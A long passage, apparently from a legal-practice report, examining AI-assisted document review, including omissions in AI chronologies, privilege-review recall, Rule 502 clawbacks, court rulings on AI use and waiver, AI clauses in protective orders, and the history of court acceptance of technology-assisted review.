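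The chronology omits a March 3 email from the manager to a large customer: "Thanks for forwarding their letter about the 6%. Usual arrangement, your contract lets us match them." The manager had therefore learned of the increase from a customer, and "the usual arrangement" was a term in that customer's contract. US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices, but a company may generally decide on its own to match a competitor's increase. With this fourth email included, the documents describe ordinary pricing.

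The model could have left the email out for several reasons. The instructions may have covered only contacts with competitors, which this email is not. The search step may have returned only the passages that best matched the question, or an earlier review may have put the email in the discard set. Even very high recall would not rule out such an omission.

A lawyer who read all three cited emails in full would find nothing wrong, because no entry cites the missing email. The investigators would have to look outside the chronology. They could search the whole collection for "usual arrangement" and read everything the manager sent or received in the days before March 4. They could also write down the best innocent explanation for the three emails and look for documents that support it. If the chronology seemed to clear the manager, they would need to look for documents that support the most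 incriminating explanation instead.

A mistake like this is especially dangerous in an internal investigation, where no opposing lawyer has a strong reason to find the March 3 email. The company might dismiss the manager or report itself to a regulator before anyone looks for the email.

### Summaries of what a witness knew

A model may also overstate what a person knew, because documents rarely record knowledge directly. Suppose the finance director received a copy of the manager's March 11 email. A model may write that "the finance director knew of the increase by March 11" and cite the email. The citation is real, but the email shows only that someone sent the director a copy. The director may have been on leave or never opened it. A careful summary would say that the director received the email and include any reply or later remark showing that the director had read it.

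A witness may accept a point early in a deposition (sworn questioning before trial) and take it back two hours later. A summary that quotes only the first answer misrepresents the testimony, even though a text search would find the quoted words where the summary places them. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats hallucinations as inherent in AI summaries of depositions. Its approach is to point out omissions and unsupported claims to the person checking the summary. Omissions are harder to spot than unsupported claims because the checker needs to know what the full transcript contains.

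Negative statements, such as "no document shows that the director knew of any agreement", are the hardest to check because there is no passage to quote. Their reliability depends on the search, including which mailboxes were chosen and which files the software could not read. A statement like this one also doesn't cover phone calls. Investigators who report finding no evidence should therefore state what they searched.

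### Cameron's argument about validation

Cameron argues that the evidence for yes-or-no labels does not carry over to summaries and chronologies. The opioid study tested neither, and the validation framework it used explicitly excludes them. Yet the licence that covers classification often includes tools for writing summaries and narratives, and lawyers already rely on these in live cases. A buyer may assume that the accuracy measured for classification applies to the other tools.

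An expert can test labels by marking a sample right or wrong, but a chronology is a single piece of writing. Two competent lawyers would choose different events and describe them differently, and neither version would be the correct one. Cameron concludes that there is no clear way to build an equivalent test, because no answer key exists. Citations cannot replace such a test. Cameron credits Maura Grossman with the point that a citation shows the tool looked at the right document, but not that it interpreted it correctly.

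As Cameron argues, a recall figure for labels does not measure the quality of a chronology, but researchers can test that quality in other ways. They can split a summary into separate statements and check each against the evidence, as Das and colleagues did with answers about legislation. They can also measure omissions by asking several lawyers to read the same documents and independently list the facts that any good summary should include, before seeing the model's version. The share of those facts that the model included would be a kind of recall. The lawyers would disagree about some of the facts, as experts also do about responsiveness.

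Such a test could still give a high score to a misleading chronology. The chronology of the April price rise would get full marks for accuracy, since every statement in it is true. If the lawyers had listed 100 facts about the case, leaving out the March 3 email might lower its score by only one point, although that email reverses the conclusion. Researchers could give more weight to facts that change the outcome, but they would first have to agree on what the outcome should be. For now, the only sound way to check a conclusion is to have a lawyer who knows the case compare it with the documents, including those the model did not cite.

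### The Justice Department's memorandum of December 2026

Prosecutors may soon ask companies for records of what their AI systems did. On December 3, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche issued guidance on how prosecutors should evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. The Department of Justice (2026) now calls AI "Super Intelligence", as an executive order in September told federal agencies to do. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) says the term's definition is broad enough to cover many ordinary business tools.

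Under the guidance, prosecutors are to judge whether a company kept good enough records to show what an AI system did and how people used it, including what they told it to do, what they decided and any warnings along the way. Sample questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve the evidence once an investigation began.

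The memorandum gives zero data retention as an example of a choice that prosecutors should examine. Under this arrangement, an AI provider does not store a customer's prompts or the model's outputs after processing them, with some exceptions. Prosecutors are to ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence, so choosing zero data retention is not a violation in itself. Robinson reports that the memorandum creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular method of keeping records. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the department also wrote that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI.

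The most direct effect is on the evidence investigators collect. If an AI agent had set the April prices, there might be no email explaining the decision. Investigators would have to look for the explanation in the agent's instructions, the data it received and the log of its actions. A chronology built only from email would show the price rise without its cause. Companies that use such agents need to preserve these records along with mailboxes when an investigation begins.

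The memorandum covers compliance programmes rather than document review, so it sets no standard for the tools investigators use. But a company that gives prosecutors an AI-written chronology should expect similar questions about it. The company could answer them if it had kept the instructions, the model version, a list of the documents searched, the original output and a record of what people changed. With those records, someone else could look for omissions such as the March 3 email. The model's rationales would be less useful for this, because they may not reflect how it arrived at its answers.

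All of this is possible even with zero data retention at the provider, because the company or its law firm can store its own copies. Those copies would contain the lawyers' instructions and extracts from confidential documents, so the team would have to protect them as carefully as the rest of the investigation file.

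## Privileged and confidential documents: how they leak

Protected material can leak from a lawsuit or investigation in two ways. A review may miss a privileged document, and the company then hands it to its opponent. Or someone may put protected material into an AI tool whose provider stores it, trains on it or passes it on. US law offers a partial remedy for the first. Protection against the second depends mostly on the provider's contract and on court orders of a kind that judges have only recently begun to write.

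### Why privilege is harder to classify than responsiveness

Attorney-client privilege covers communications between a client and a lawyer that were made to obtain or give legal advice and that they meant to keep, and did keep, confidential. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) applied this three-part test to a criminal defendant's conversations with a chatbot.

A document's wording is often not enough to tell whether it is privileged. Suppose a sales manager wrote, "Is the usual arrangement a problem?" The message is probably privileged if it went to the company's lawyer, but not if it went to a colleague in sales. If the manager then forwarded the lawyer's answer to a customer, the company may have lost the privilege. To label these messages correctly, a reviewer has to know which addresses belong to lawyers, which side each lawyer is on, and who else received a copy.

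Even with that information, someone has to decide whether legal advice was the purpose. In-house lawyers also give business advice, and employees copy them on messages about delivery dates. Judges can disagree about purpose too. Favro's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* describes *In re FirstEnergy*, in which a lower court ordered a company to disclose documents from two internal investigations because it thought the company had hired lawyers for them mainly for business reasons. A federal appeals court reversed the order because the investigations dealt with legal questions raised by serious criminal and civil allegations. So an expert's reference coding for privilege will also contain debatable labels.

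Older classifiers have been worse at finding privileged documents than at finding responsive ones. Cimplifi's *Relativity aiR for Privilege* (2025), a white paper from a reseller of that product, attributes this to their heavy reliance on a document's text. Many lawyers still have people check each document for privilege, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026).

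Another common way to screen for privileged documents is to use search terms, such as lawyers' names. Keeling et al. (2019) found that carefully chosen terms, including some that practitioners had thought too imprecise, identified a significant portion of the privileged documents. But searching by name misses any lawyer who was left off the list.

### From a list of lawyers to a privilege log

Relativity's *aiR for Privilege* describes a product, separate from aiR Review, that combines a language model with older machine learning and a map of who writes to whom. The product does not accept documents that have no extracted text or more than 170 KB of it, so the team has to check those files in another way, as with aiR Review. Relativity tested the product mainly on documents in English.

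In Relativity, the team can start by uploading lists of known lawyers and law firms. The software sorts the email domains and matches those that belong to the same organisation. A person then marks each individual or firm as someone whose presence on a message confers privilege, breaks it or makes no difference. This work is divided into up to four rounds because the software needs some human labels before it can predict roles.

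This step took a lawyer at Arnold & Porter almost two weeks on about 500,000 documents in an antitrust case. In another matter, the software also found 349 lawyers the case team didn't know about, according to Relativity's *IntrepidX Cuts $46,800 in Privilege Review Costs*.

One wrong entry about a person can affect every message they sent or received. Relativity's *Prioritize documents for review* tells users who find a missed document to check whether someone marked a lawyer as neutral or failed to link one of the lawyer's aliases to the right person. The product also saves these decisions for later projects, including some on other matters involving the same client. This saves time, but it can repeat an old mistake or preserve an outdated label, for example when a company lawyer has moved to a commercial job.

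Users of aiR for Privilege don't need to write a prompt. The product applies US standards and gets the facts of the case largely from the list of names. Epiq, a competing vendor, lets users edit the instructions for each matter and jurisdiction.

The software predicts whether each document is privileged and assigns it to a category. Relativity expects high precision in categories such as "wholly privileged". It expects low precision in two others, one for messages that involve a lawyer but contain no apparent advice and one for documents that contain legal jargon but no advice. A borderline category holds documents whose status the model could not determine without outside context.

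Email chains need extra care. If a chain starts with legal advice and an outsider joins later, Relativity's tool labels the whole document not privileged. If an outsider takes part early on and drops out before the legal advice begins, it labels the whole document privileged.

Both rules can produce mistakes. In the first case, a court may decide that the employee who forwarded the advice had no authority to give up the company's privilege. Work product also survives some disclosures that would end attorney-client privilege. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Braswell (2026) restates the usual rule that a party loses work-product protection by disclosing material to an adversary or making it much more likely that an adversary will obtain it. If a manager sends a lawyer's case analysis to a friendly consultant, the analysis may still be protected even though the software clears the chain for release.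 In the second case, the early messages may not be privileged, so the company should redact the advice and produce the rest.

The tool drafts a log description for every document it predicts to be privileged. Relativity's *Use Draft Log Descriptions* sets out a standard form that includes the type of document and the legal action that makes it privileged, such as providing legal advice.

A privilege log entry that reads "Email chain providing legal advice" could describe thousands of documents and gives the requesting party little to assess, while "Email advising that the usual arrangement may breach antitrust law" would reveal the advice itself. Because the model writes these entries from the privileged text, a person should read them before the log goes out. In the matter with the 349 unknown lawyers, the software drafted 10,000 entries overnight. Checking them all at one minute each would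 take about 167 hours.

Relativity designed the tool to favor recall over precision, so the company tells users to review the documents the tool predicts are privileged and to sample the rest. The Arnold & Porter lawyer sampled both groups and found the categories very useful for deciding what to read, but made little use of the model's written rationales.

Relativity advises people checking documents labeled "not privileged" to confirm that the rationale for each label is correct. This is quick, but it would be safer to have them review a shuffled sample of documents labeled "privileged" and "not privileged" without seeing the labels or rationales.

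The team should also compare its decisions on different copies of the same email. The sales manager's question to the lawyer may appear in three mailboxes and several longer chains, and producing any one copy reveals the question even if the company withholds the rest.

### Measured recall for privilege

Almost all published recall figures for language models on attorney-client privilege come from vendors. Relativity estimates that aiR for Privilege has recall above 99%, and adds that errors in the list of names can cause it to miss documents. Its help page does not describe the documents or the reference coding used for the estimate.

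Relativity's *Fortune 100 Telecom Company Cuts Review Time by 80%* describes an unnamed company that ran the tool on 93,000 documents contract lawyers had already reviewed for privilege. Relativity reports 99% recall and 91% precision, and says the tool found over 5,000 privileged documents the lawyers had missed. If that count is right, the original review would have released thousands of privileged documents, some of them about case strategy.

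The case study doesn't explain who decided that the 5,000 documents were privileged, or how. If the company's lawyer examined only the documents on which the software and the contract lawyers disagreed, any privileged documents both had missed would be left out of the 5,000, and true recall would be below 99%. The same weakness affects older research. *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms* (2019) measured the recall of a list of more than 5,500 search terms against the documents that lawyers had coded as privileged, so a privileged document the lawyers overlooked could not lower the result.

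How a team treats attachments can also raise the figure. Lawyers call an email and its attachments a family, and some teams give every member of a family the same privilege label. Relativity's *Calculate accuracy* suggests comparing the predictions with labels that people gave to each document individually. Without such labels, it tells users not to count a document as missed if another member of its family was predicted to be privileged. This is fair if the team withholds whole families. If the team decides on each attachment separately, some of the uncounted documents could still reach the opponent.

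The Arnold & Porter article reports a saving of about 75% compared with the estimated cost of a full human review, but gives no recall figure.

There is very little independent evidence. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026) tests a locally run language model on the deliberative-process privilege, which lets US government agencies withhold records of their internal deliberations. The model labels single sentences, and the test does not cover communications with lawyers. In the earlier study that the paper uses for comparison, the best recall of older classifiers ranged from 60% on the hardest batch of documents to 78% on the easiest. This gap suggests that a tool's recall on one collection may be a poor guide to its recall on the next, though neither figure is a reasonable estimate for attorney-client privilege.

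No independent study appears to have measured a current language model's recall in identifying documents protected by attorney-client privilege in a real matter. Sinha and colleagues simulated a privilege review, but they used synthetic documents and GPT-4o, an older model.

### What 95% recall would release

Suppose a company has 100,000 responsive documents, of which 5,000 are privileged. A privilege review with 95% recall finds 4,750 of the privileged documents, and the other 250 go to the opponent unless a later check stops them. At 99% recall, the review would miss 50, and at 90% it would miss 500.

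A recall of 95% would be excellent for responsiveness, where many of the missed documents may repeat information found in others. For privilege, the same recall would miss 250 of 5,000 privileged documents, and one of those might contain the lawyer's opinion that the company will lose. For a similar reason, *To Redact, or not to Redact?* relies mainly on recall and the F2 score, a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight than precision.

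The missed documents are also hard to find by sampling. If the review wrongly withheld nothing, the production would contain 95,250 documents, of which 0.26% would be privileged. A random sample of 300 would have about a 45% chance of containing none of them. With a sample of 1,000, that chance falls to about 7%, but the sample would contain only two or three privileged documents on average, and removing those would leave almost all the others in the production.

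Lawyers need to find out why each document in the sample was missed. If one of them came from an outside lawyer whom someone had marked as neutral, a search for that lawyer's name might find dozens more. The team can also search the whole production for law-firm domains and for words such as "privileged". If a second check found 80% of the 250 missed documents, the company would release the other 50. But the second check will probably do worse if it relies on the same list of lawyers as the first, because both checks will miss documents from any lawyer who isn't on the list.

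Lowering the threshold for privilege would catch more of these documents, but the company would also withhold more documents that it owes the other side. At 91% precision, the 4,750 correct labels would come with about 470 incorrect ones. Judges may order a party to review such claims again. Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that a federal judge did so for 300 of Meta's privilege claims in the litigation over social media addiction. The plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation for attorney-client privilege.

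### Getting a document back

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), disclosing a privileged document in a federal case does not waive the privilege if the disclosure was inadvertent, the party took reasonable steps to prevent it, and the party acted promptly and reasonably to correct it. According to the rule's explanatory note, using advanced software to screen for privilege may count as reasonable steps, depending on the circumstances.

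*Mt. Hawley v. Felman* (2010) illustrates the risk of relying on unchecked software. A federal court in West Virginia held that Felman, a manufacturer, had waived privilege in an email it had produced by mistake. According to Decover's summary, the company had not sampled the production or run simple searches for documents it knew were sensitive. Felman had also released 377 other privileged items, and it learned of the error from its opponent.

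No published decision appears to have applied Rule 502(b) to a privilege review by a language model. A company that had released 250 documents by mistake would have a stronger argument that it took care if it could show that it had reviewed a blind sample, corrected its list of lawyers and run a final search by name. A vendor's estimate of 99% recall would be weaker evidence, because it is based on other people's documents.

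Rule 502(d) offers stronger protection by letting a federal judge order that disclosures connected with the case do not waive privilege or work-product protection, either in that case or in any other federal or state proceeding. The order can apply regardless of how careful the party was, but the parties need to draft it precisely.

Favro illustrates this with *FTC v. Amazon* (2025). After reviewing some of its documents for privilege a second time, Amazon demanded the return of those it had already produced. The plaintiffs argued that Amazon had meant to produce them, and that Rule 502(d) did not apply under an earlier decision by the same judge, *De Coster v. Amazon*. Judge John Chun sided with Amazon. Unlike the order in *De Coster*, this order stated plainly that Rule 502(b) did not apply. Favro advises parties to include such a statement along with a clear reference to Rule 502(d).

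A recipient that has to return, set aside or destroy a document can ask the judge to decide whether the privilege claim is valid. If the recipient has already shared the document, it must take reasonable steps to get the document back. When both sides use AI, those steps should include removing the document from any review platform and deleting summaries or chronologies based on it.

None of these remedies can make the opponent's lawyers forget what they read. Suppose the email contains the company lawyer's view that the finance director would make a poor witness. The opponent's lawyers are not allowed to quote it, but they might question the director for longer or reject a settlement they would otherwise have accepted. The company would find it very hard to prove that the email was the reason.

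Rule 502 does not bind courts in other countries. Rule 502(b) covers only inadvertent disclosure, so it would not help a company that deliberately gave prosecutors an AI-written chronology containing its lawyers' analysis.

### Whether using an AI tool gives up protection

The most prominent ruling on this question is *Heppner*. Prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, an executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, Heppner used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on possible defence arguments. FBI agents later seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff, of the federal court in Manhattan, ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected the documents from the prosecutors.

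Rakoff found that the documents failed at least two parts of the privilege test because Claude is not a lawyer and the exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed the company to collect users' prompts and Claude's answers, train on both, and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.

The purpose of the exchanges was a closer question, because Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude so that he could talk to them. But they had not told him to use it, and Rakoff held that giving them the results later could not make the documents privileged. The work-product claim failed because the lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor requested them, and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy when Heppner created them.

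Rakoff wrote in the ruling that even if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. An employee who pastes a lawyer's email into a consumer chatbot to get a summary runs the same risk. But Rakoff suggested that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent, such as an outside expert, whose involvement can leave the privilege intact. A law firm that runs a review itself, on a platform whose contract promises confidentiality, is much closer to that situation.

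Other courts have been more protective. On the day Rakoff first announced his decision, a magistrate judge in Detroit decided *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case in which the plaintiff had no lawyer. According to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, the judge held that the plaintiff had not waived work-product protection by using AI programs, because they are "tools, not persons". McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes that the ruling did not address attorney-client privilege.

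*Morgan v. V2X*, decided in Colorado on March 30, also involved a plaintiff without a lawyer. Archie Morgan was suing a former employer for discrimination. The company wanted to know which AI tool Morgan had used on its confidential documents, and Morgan claimed that the choice of tool was work product.

Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell held that the work-product doctrine can protect the AI materials of people who represent themselves. She distinguished *Heppner* for two reasons. First, *Heppner* was a criminal case, whereas the civil rule expressly protects material prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer. Second, Heppner had acted apart from his lawyers, while a person without a lawyer is both party and advocate.

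Morgan still had to name the tool because he had not shown how its name would reveal his thinking. Whether a party must disclose its instructions to a model is a separate question.

The two judges also disagreed about the provider's access to data. Rakoff treated Anthropic's privacy policy as strong evidence that nothing typed into Claude was confidential. Braswell compared AI tools with email services, which also hold people's messages, and wrote that a provider's data collection does not end every expectation of privacy. She added that the provider is very unlikely to give the material to an adversary unless legal process compels it.

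That last argument supports work-product protection but is weaker for attorney-client privilege, which a client can lose by disclosing a message even to an outsider who is not an adversary. *Morgan* and *Warner* therefore offer little help to someone who has put a privileged email into a public chatbot. All three decisions came from trial courts and do not bind other courts.

### What parties may do with the other side's documents

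A protective order limits how the parties may use and share the material they receive in discovery. Judges have started to add clauses about AI to these orders because a recipient can easily upload an entire production to a chatbot.

In *Morgan*, both sides proposed wording and Braswell wrote her own. Parties may put confidential information into an AI tool only if the provider's contract meets these conditions:

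- It forbids the provider to store or use inputs to train or improve its model.
- It forbids disclosure to third parties unless this is essential to delivering the service, and those third parties must accept equally protective terms.
- It lets the user remove or delete all confidential information on request.

The party must also keep a written record of these protections. Braswell acknowledged that the clause would rule out most free and low-cost tools, and that people without lawyers may be unable to get or afford business accounts that comply. She therefore warned both sides against marking too many documents as confidential. The clause does not restrict using AI for work that involves no confidential information.

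Five days earlier, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas had gone further in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc.* People living near a chemical plant in Kansas City were suing its past and present owners over emissions. The protective order already limited the parties to closed AI tools for confidential material, meaning secure systems that do not train a shared model on that material. The defendants asked for the same limit on everything produced in discovery, and Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell agreed.

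Mitchell's main reason for the limit was that a party cannot, in practice, retrieve or delete data from an open tool that uses it for continual training. If a production contained a privileged document, the right to have it returned would be worth little. Mitchell also cited the security of the chemical industry and European privacy law, which applied to two of the defendants. She expected the limit to encourage fuller productions, because a party that feared public exposure might hold back or redact more.

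The plaintiffs reasonably asked why uploading non-confidential documents to an AI tool would do more harm than posting them on a public website, which the order allowed. Mitchell answered that AI tools could make information available to the public on a far larger scale, and that a party could not effectively retrieve it. But a document posted online can also become impossible to retrieve. The defendants also had not filed an affidavit from a security expert, although the plaintiffs did not directly answer the defendants' claim about deletion. Mitchell's reasoning is strongest for tools that train on what users upload, and weaker for public tools that let users switch training off.

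Mitchell also rejected the plaintiffs' complaint about cost because they had not estimated it and the limit applied equally to both sides. Braswell recognised in *Morgan* that the same rule can still cost one side more than the other.

### An agent with access to a folder

*Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a case decided in Kansas on December 2, 2026, that concerned an AI agent rather than a chatbot. Alan Tillman, whom Airbnb is suing over trademarks, had no lawyer and kept the company's confidential files on his hard drive. He let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, open the folder containing them while it worked on the case. Under the protective order, anyone who intended to "submit" confidential material to an AI tool first had to certify in writing that they could delete the material from the tool, keep unauthorised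 people out and use a secure environment.

Tillman had not certified anything. He argued that he had not uploaded any files, though he conceded that the program had reviewed an expert's report. Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the program access to the files amounted to submitting them. This makes technical sense, because an agent of this kind usually runs on a model on the provider's servers and has to send it the text of any file it reads, even if the file itself stays on the user's drive.

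Wieland permanently barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material, ordered him to move the files where his AI tools could not access them, and awarded Airbnb its reasonable expenses for the sanctions motion. She refused to ban him from using AI in the rest of the case or to strike the filings he had written with its help. Either side may still file objections with the district judge.

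The ruling also matters to law firms, because a lawyer can make the same mistake by giving a desktop agent access to a case folder that contains the other side's production. A model that runs entirely on the firm's own computers would not send the text to a provider, but the firm would still need to check whether the order's wording covers that use.

### The terms courts now ask for

Two more orders show how widely the clauses vary. Law360's *4 Emerging Approaches to AI Protective Order Language* describes a 2025 order in Minnesota that bans all generative AI platforms for confidential data. The ban is easy to apply, but it makes no distinction between a secure review platform and a free chatbot. JetStream Security's *Nevada Federal Court Bars Uploading Discovery Into Public AI Tools* describes a looser order that both parties agreed to.

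| Case | Material covered | AI tools a recipient may use |
|---|---|---|
| *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council* (Minnesota, July 2025) | Confidential | No generative AI |
| *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* (Kansas, March 2026) | Everything produced in discovery | Closed tools, after notice to the other side, with deletion when the case ends |
| *Morgan v. V2X* (Colorado, March 2026) | Confidential | Tools whose contracts bar training and most disclosure, and allow deletion |
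| *Stansfield v. IBM* (Nevada, April 2026) | Confidential | Public tools only if the user can prevent training on the data |
| *Airbnb v. Tillman* (Kansas, order entered March 2026) | Confidential | Tools for which the recipient has first certified deletion, access limits and security |

Bloomberg Government's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* calls such orders a practical workaround, because they control where documents go without settling when AI use waives privilege. That is accurate for *Jeffries*, but *Morgan* did decide that using AI does not automatically waive work-product protection. It left open whether AI use waives attorney-client privilege.

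A party can comply with one of these orders and still break another. A public chatbot with training switched off might satisfy the Nevada order, but it would violate the Colorado one if its provider could share inputs freely. In Minnesota, even an expensive closed platform could not be used for confidential data. Firms that handle many cases therefore have to check each order before they load the other side's documents. The Arnold & Porter article similarly advises finding out, before starting work on a client's own documents, whether the vendor keeps the data or trains on it.

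Deletion may be the hardest term to verify. Tillman told Airbnb that he could erase his own folder and the saved outputs, but could not certify what happened in the provider's retention and backup systems. A law firm can't inspect those systems either. Before giving the tool access, it needs the provider's written commitment to delete the data, including any backups, so that it can honestly certify deletion.

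## How courts came to accept machine classification, 2012 to 2020

American courts decided whether a party may use software to sort its documents years before language models could do the work. The rulings came from trial courts, mostly from the magistrate judges who manage discovery, so they do not bind other courts. But judges cited one another, and by 2015 a producing party that wanted to use technology-assisted review (TAR) could expect a court to allow it.

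### The first approval

Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in Manhattan, appears to have been the first judge to approve machine classification, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012). Five women had sued the advertising company Publicis and its American public relations subsidiary, MSL, for gender discrimination, and MSL had about three million emails to search. Both sides accepted "predictive coding", then a common name for technology-assisted review (TAR), but disagreed about how MSL should run it.

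MSL wanted to read and produce only the 40,000 highest-scoring documents, which it expected to cost $200,000. Peck called this a "pig in a poke". Until the software had ranked the emails, nobody could know how many important ones would fall below the cut-off.

Under the protocol Peck approved, MSL's senior lawyers labelled a random sample of 2,399 documents to train the software. They added documents they had picked themselves and the top results of keyword searches, including about 4,000 documents from searches the plaintiffs suggested. Seven rounds of corrections followed, each covering at least 500 documents, and Peck was prepared to order more if the software's predictions had not stabilised. Finally, the lawyers would read 2,399 random documents from the discard set. MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every unprivileged document it looked at during this process, including irrelevant ones.

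The plaintiffs objected that the protocol set no limit on how many relevant documents the final sample could contain. Peck thought it was too early to set one, because a single highly damaging email might require retraining the software, while several that repeated known facts might not matter. He also held that the legal test for expert evidence did not apply, because a party would offer the emails themselves at trial, regardless of how it had found them.

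Peck relied partly on research, including Grossman and Cormack's 2011 study and Blair and Maron's experiment. He also cited the 2010 merger-investigation study by Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot, in which two computer systems matched an earlier human review at least as well as new human reviewers did. The new reviewers were a weak benchmark, since their labels overlapped with the original ones by only about 16%. The research gave good reason to doubt that manual review was the gold standard, but it could not show that MSL's software would work on MSL's emails. The plaintiffs had to depend on the protocol's checks for that.

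The plaintiffs objected to Magistrate Judge Peck's orders, but District Judge Andrew Carter upheld them in April 2012, according to *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*.

### The producing party chooses its method

Three years later, in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale S.A.* (Peck, 2015), Peck wrote that it was now "black letter law" that courts would permit TAR when the producing party wanted it. The two mining companies had already agreed on a protocol that required each to tell the other which software it was using, who was in charge of it and which documents the software would process. Each would also share the unprivileged documents from its control and training sets with their labels, and the other side would have five or ten business days to dispute the labels. A person had to review every document the software could not evaluate. At the end, each company would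 sample the documents the software had rejected and disclose the recall implied by the sample.

Peck approved the agreement and added that courts should not hold technology-assisted review (TAR) to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review. He reasoned that parties would stop using TAR if they expected to spend more on defending it in court than it saved them in review.

*Hyles v. City of New York* raised the opposite problem because the requesting party wanted TAR. Pauline Hyles, who worked for the city's Finance Department, alleged discrimination and asked the court to make the city use it. The city preferred keyword searches, objecting to TAR's cost and doubting that the two sides could agree on training examples. Peck (2016) agreed with Hyles that TAR was generally cheaper and better, but refused to order it.

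Peck based the refusal on Principle 6 of the Sedona Principles, guidelines from the Sedona Conference, a non-profit legal research institute. Under that principle, responding parties are "best situated" to choose how they search for and produce their own electronic documents. The city had to produce reasonable and proportional results, but it did not have to use the best tool. Peck added that TAR might one day become so common that refusing to use it would be unreasonable.

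If Hyles later showed that the production was deficient, the city might have to repeat its search. She would have to prove this without seeing the discard set, using evidence from elsewhere. For example, Hyles said she had emailed a discrimination complaint to a personnel officer, and the city denied that the complaint existed. Peck ruled that if the email turned up in her own mailbox, she could have the officer's emails searched too. A requesting party without such inside knowledge would find it much harder to prove that anything was missing.

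A producing party can also give up its choice of review method by agreement. Peck's *Rio Tinto* opinion describes a 2014 Nevada case in which the insurer Progressive had agreed to have people review every document that matched the search terms. Progressive later wanted to use TAR on those documents instead, and the judge held it to the agreement. In Tennessee the same year, another judge let Bridgestone make a similar switch in its case against IBM.

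### Search terms before the classifier

Many producing parties cull documents with search terms before they apply TAR, and Grossman and Cormack note that lawyers then presume the excluded documents are non-responsive. The culling can lower true recall without any sign of it in the final check.

Suppose a company collects a million documents, of which 10,000 are responsive. Its search terms match 200,000 documents, including 7,500 of the responsive ones, or 75%. A classifier then finds 85% of those 7,500, which is 6,375. Overall recall is 0.75 × 0.85, or about 64%.

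A check that samples only the 200,000 matching documents would still put recall at about 85%, because it leaves out the other 2,500 responsive documents, which never entered the review. No classifier or language model, even a perfect one, could raise overall recall above 75%. If the company sampled the 800,000 excluded documents, it would find that only about 0.3% of them were responsive, but these make up a quarter of all responsive documents.

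Robert Miller, a federal judge in Indiana, had to decide whether a company could narrow its documents by keyword before applying TAR in *In re Biomet M2a Magnum Hip Implant Products Liability Litigation* (2013). Biomet, which faced hundreds of plaintiffs, had used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million, then removed duplicates and applied TAR to the remaining 2.5 million. The plaintiffs asked it to apply TAR to all 19.5 million and let both sides train the software together. Biomet had offered to add search terms that the plaintiffs suggested, but they said they did not know the company's vocabulary well enough to suggest any.

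Miller ruled in April 2013 that Biomet had met its obligations. Starting again would cost the company a million dollars or more, and its random samples suggested that "a comparatively modest number of documents would be found". The plaintiffs would have to pay for the larger search if they wanted it.

The samples do not support the word "modest". At 99% confidence, they put the responsive share at 1.37% to 2.47% of the whole collection and 0.55% to 1.33% of the documents that contained none of the keywords. Backstop LLP's *Federal court approves pre-predictive coding keyword filtration based on faulty math* (2013) calculates from these ranges that the keywords excluded about 86,000 to 207,000 responsive documents and kept 22% to 82% of all responsive documents. Backstop sold competing software, but anyone can check the calculation.

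Those two extremes are unlikely, because each pairs the highest value of one estimate with the lowest of the other. The midpoints of the two ranges imply about 374,000 responsive documents. The keywords excluded about 147,000 of these, which would put the recall of the keyword step at about 61%. If TAR then found 75% of the remaining responsive documents, a figure the plaintiffs had taken from a law journal, overall recall would be about 46%.

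Miller may still have reached a defensible result. According to Backstop, Biomet estimated the extra vendor charges at about $2 million, or roughly $14 for each of the 147,000 documents, some of which would have been duplicates. That figure excludes the cost of having lawyers read them. But whether $14 a document is too much depends on how many documents there are and what they might prove, and Miller did not calculate the cost per document.

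Seven years later, the same issue came up in *Livingston v. City of Chicago* (Kim, 2020). The parties had spent nearly a year litigating how the city should collect and search its emails. The court ordered the city to apply the plaintiffs' own search terms, which matched 192,000 emails. The city then said it would use Relativity's active-learning tool on those emails and stop reviewing once the remaining emails seemed unlikely to be responsive.

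In *Plaintiffs' Motion for Compliance with the Court-Ordered ESI Protocol* (2020), the plaintiffs objected that the city could withhold emails containing the agreed terms without anyone having read them. They asked the court either to forbid this or to make the city run the tool on the whole collection under their proposed protocol.

Magistrate Judge Young Kim refused both requests. The city was best placed to choose its method, and the plaintiffs' demand that it work out a protocol with them had "no foothold in the federal rules". Starting again would also be wasteful in a case almost four years old.

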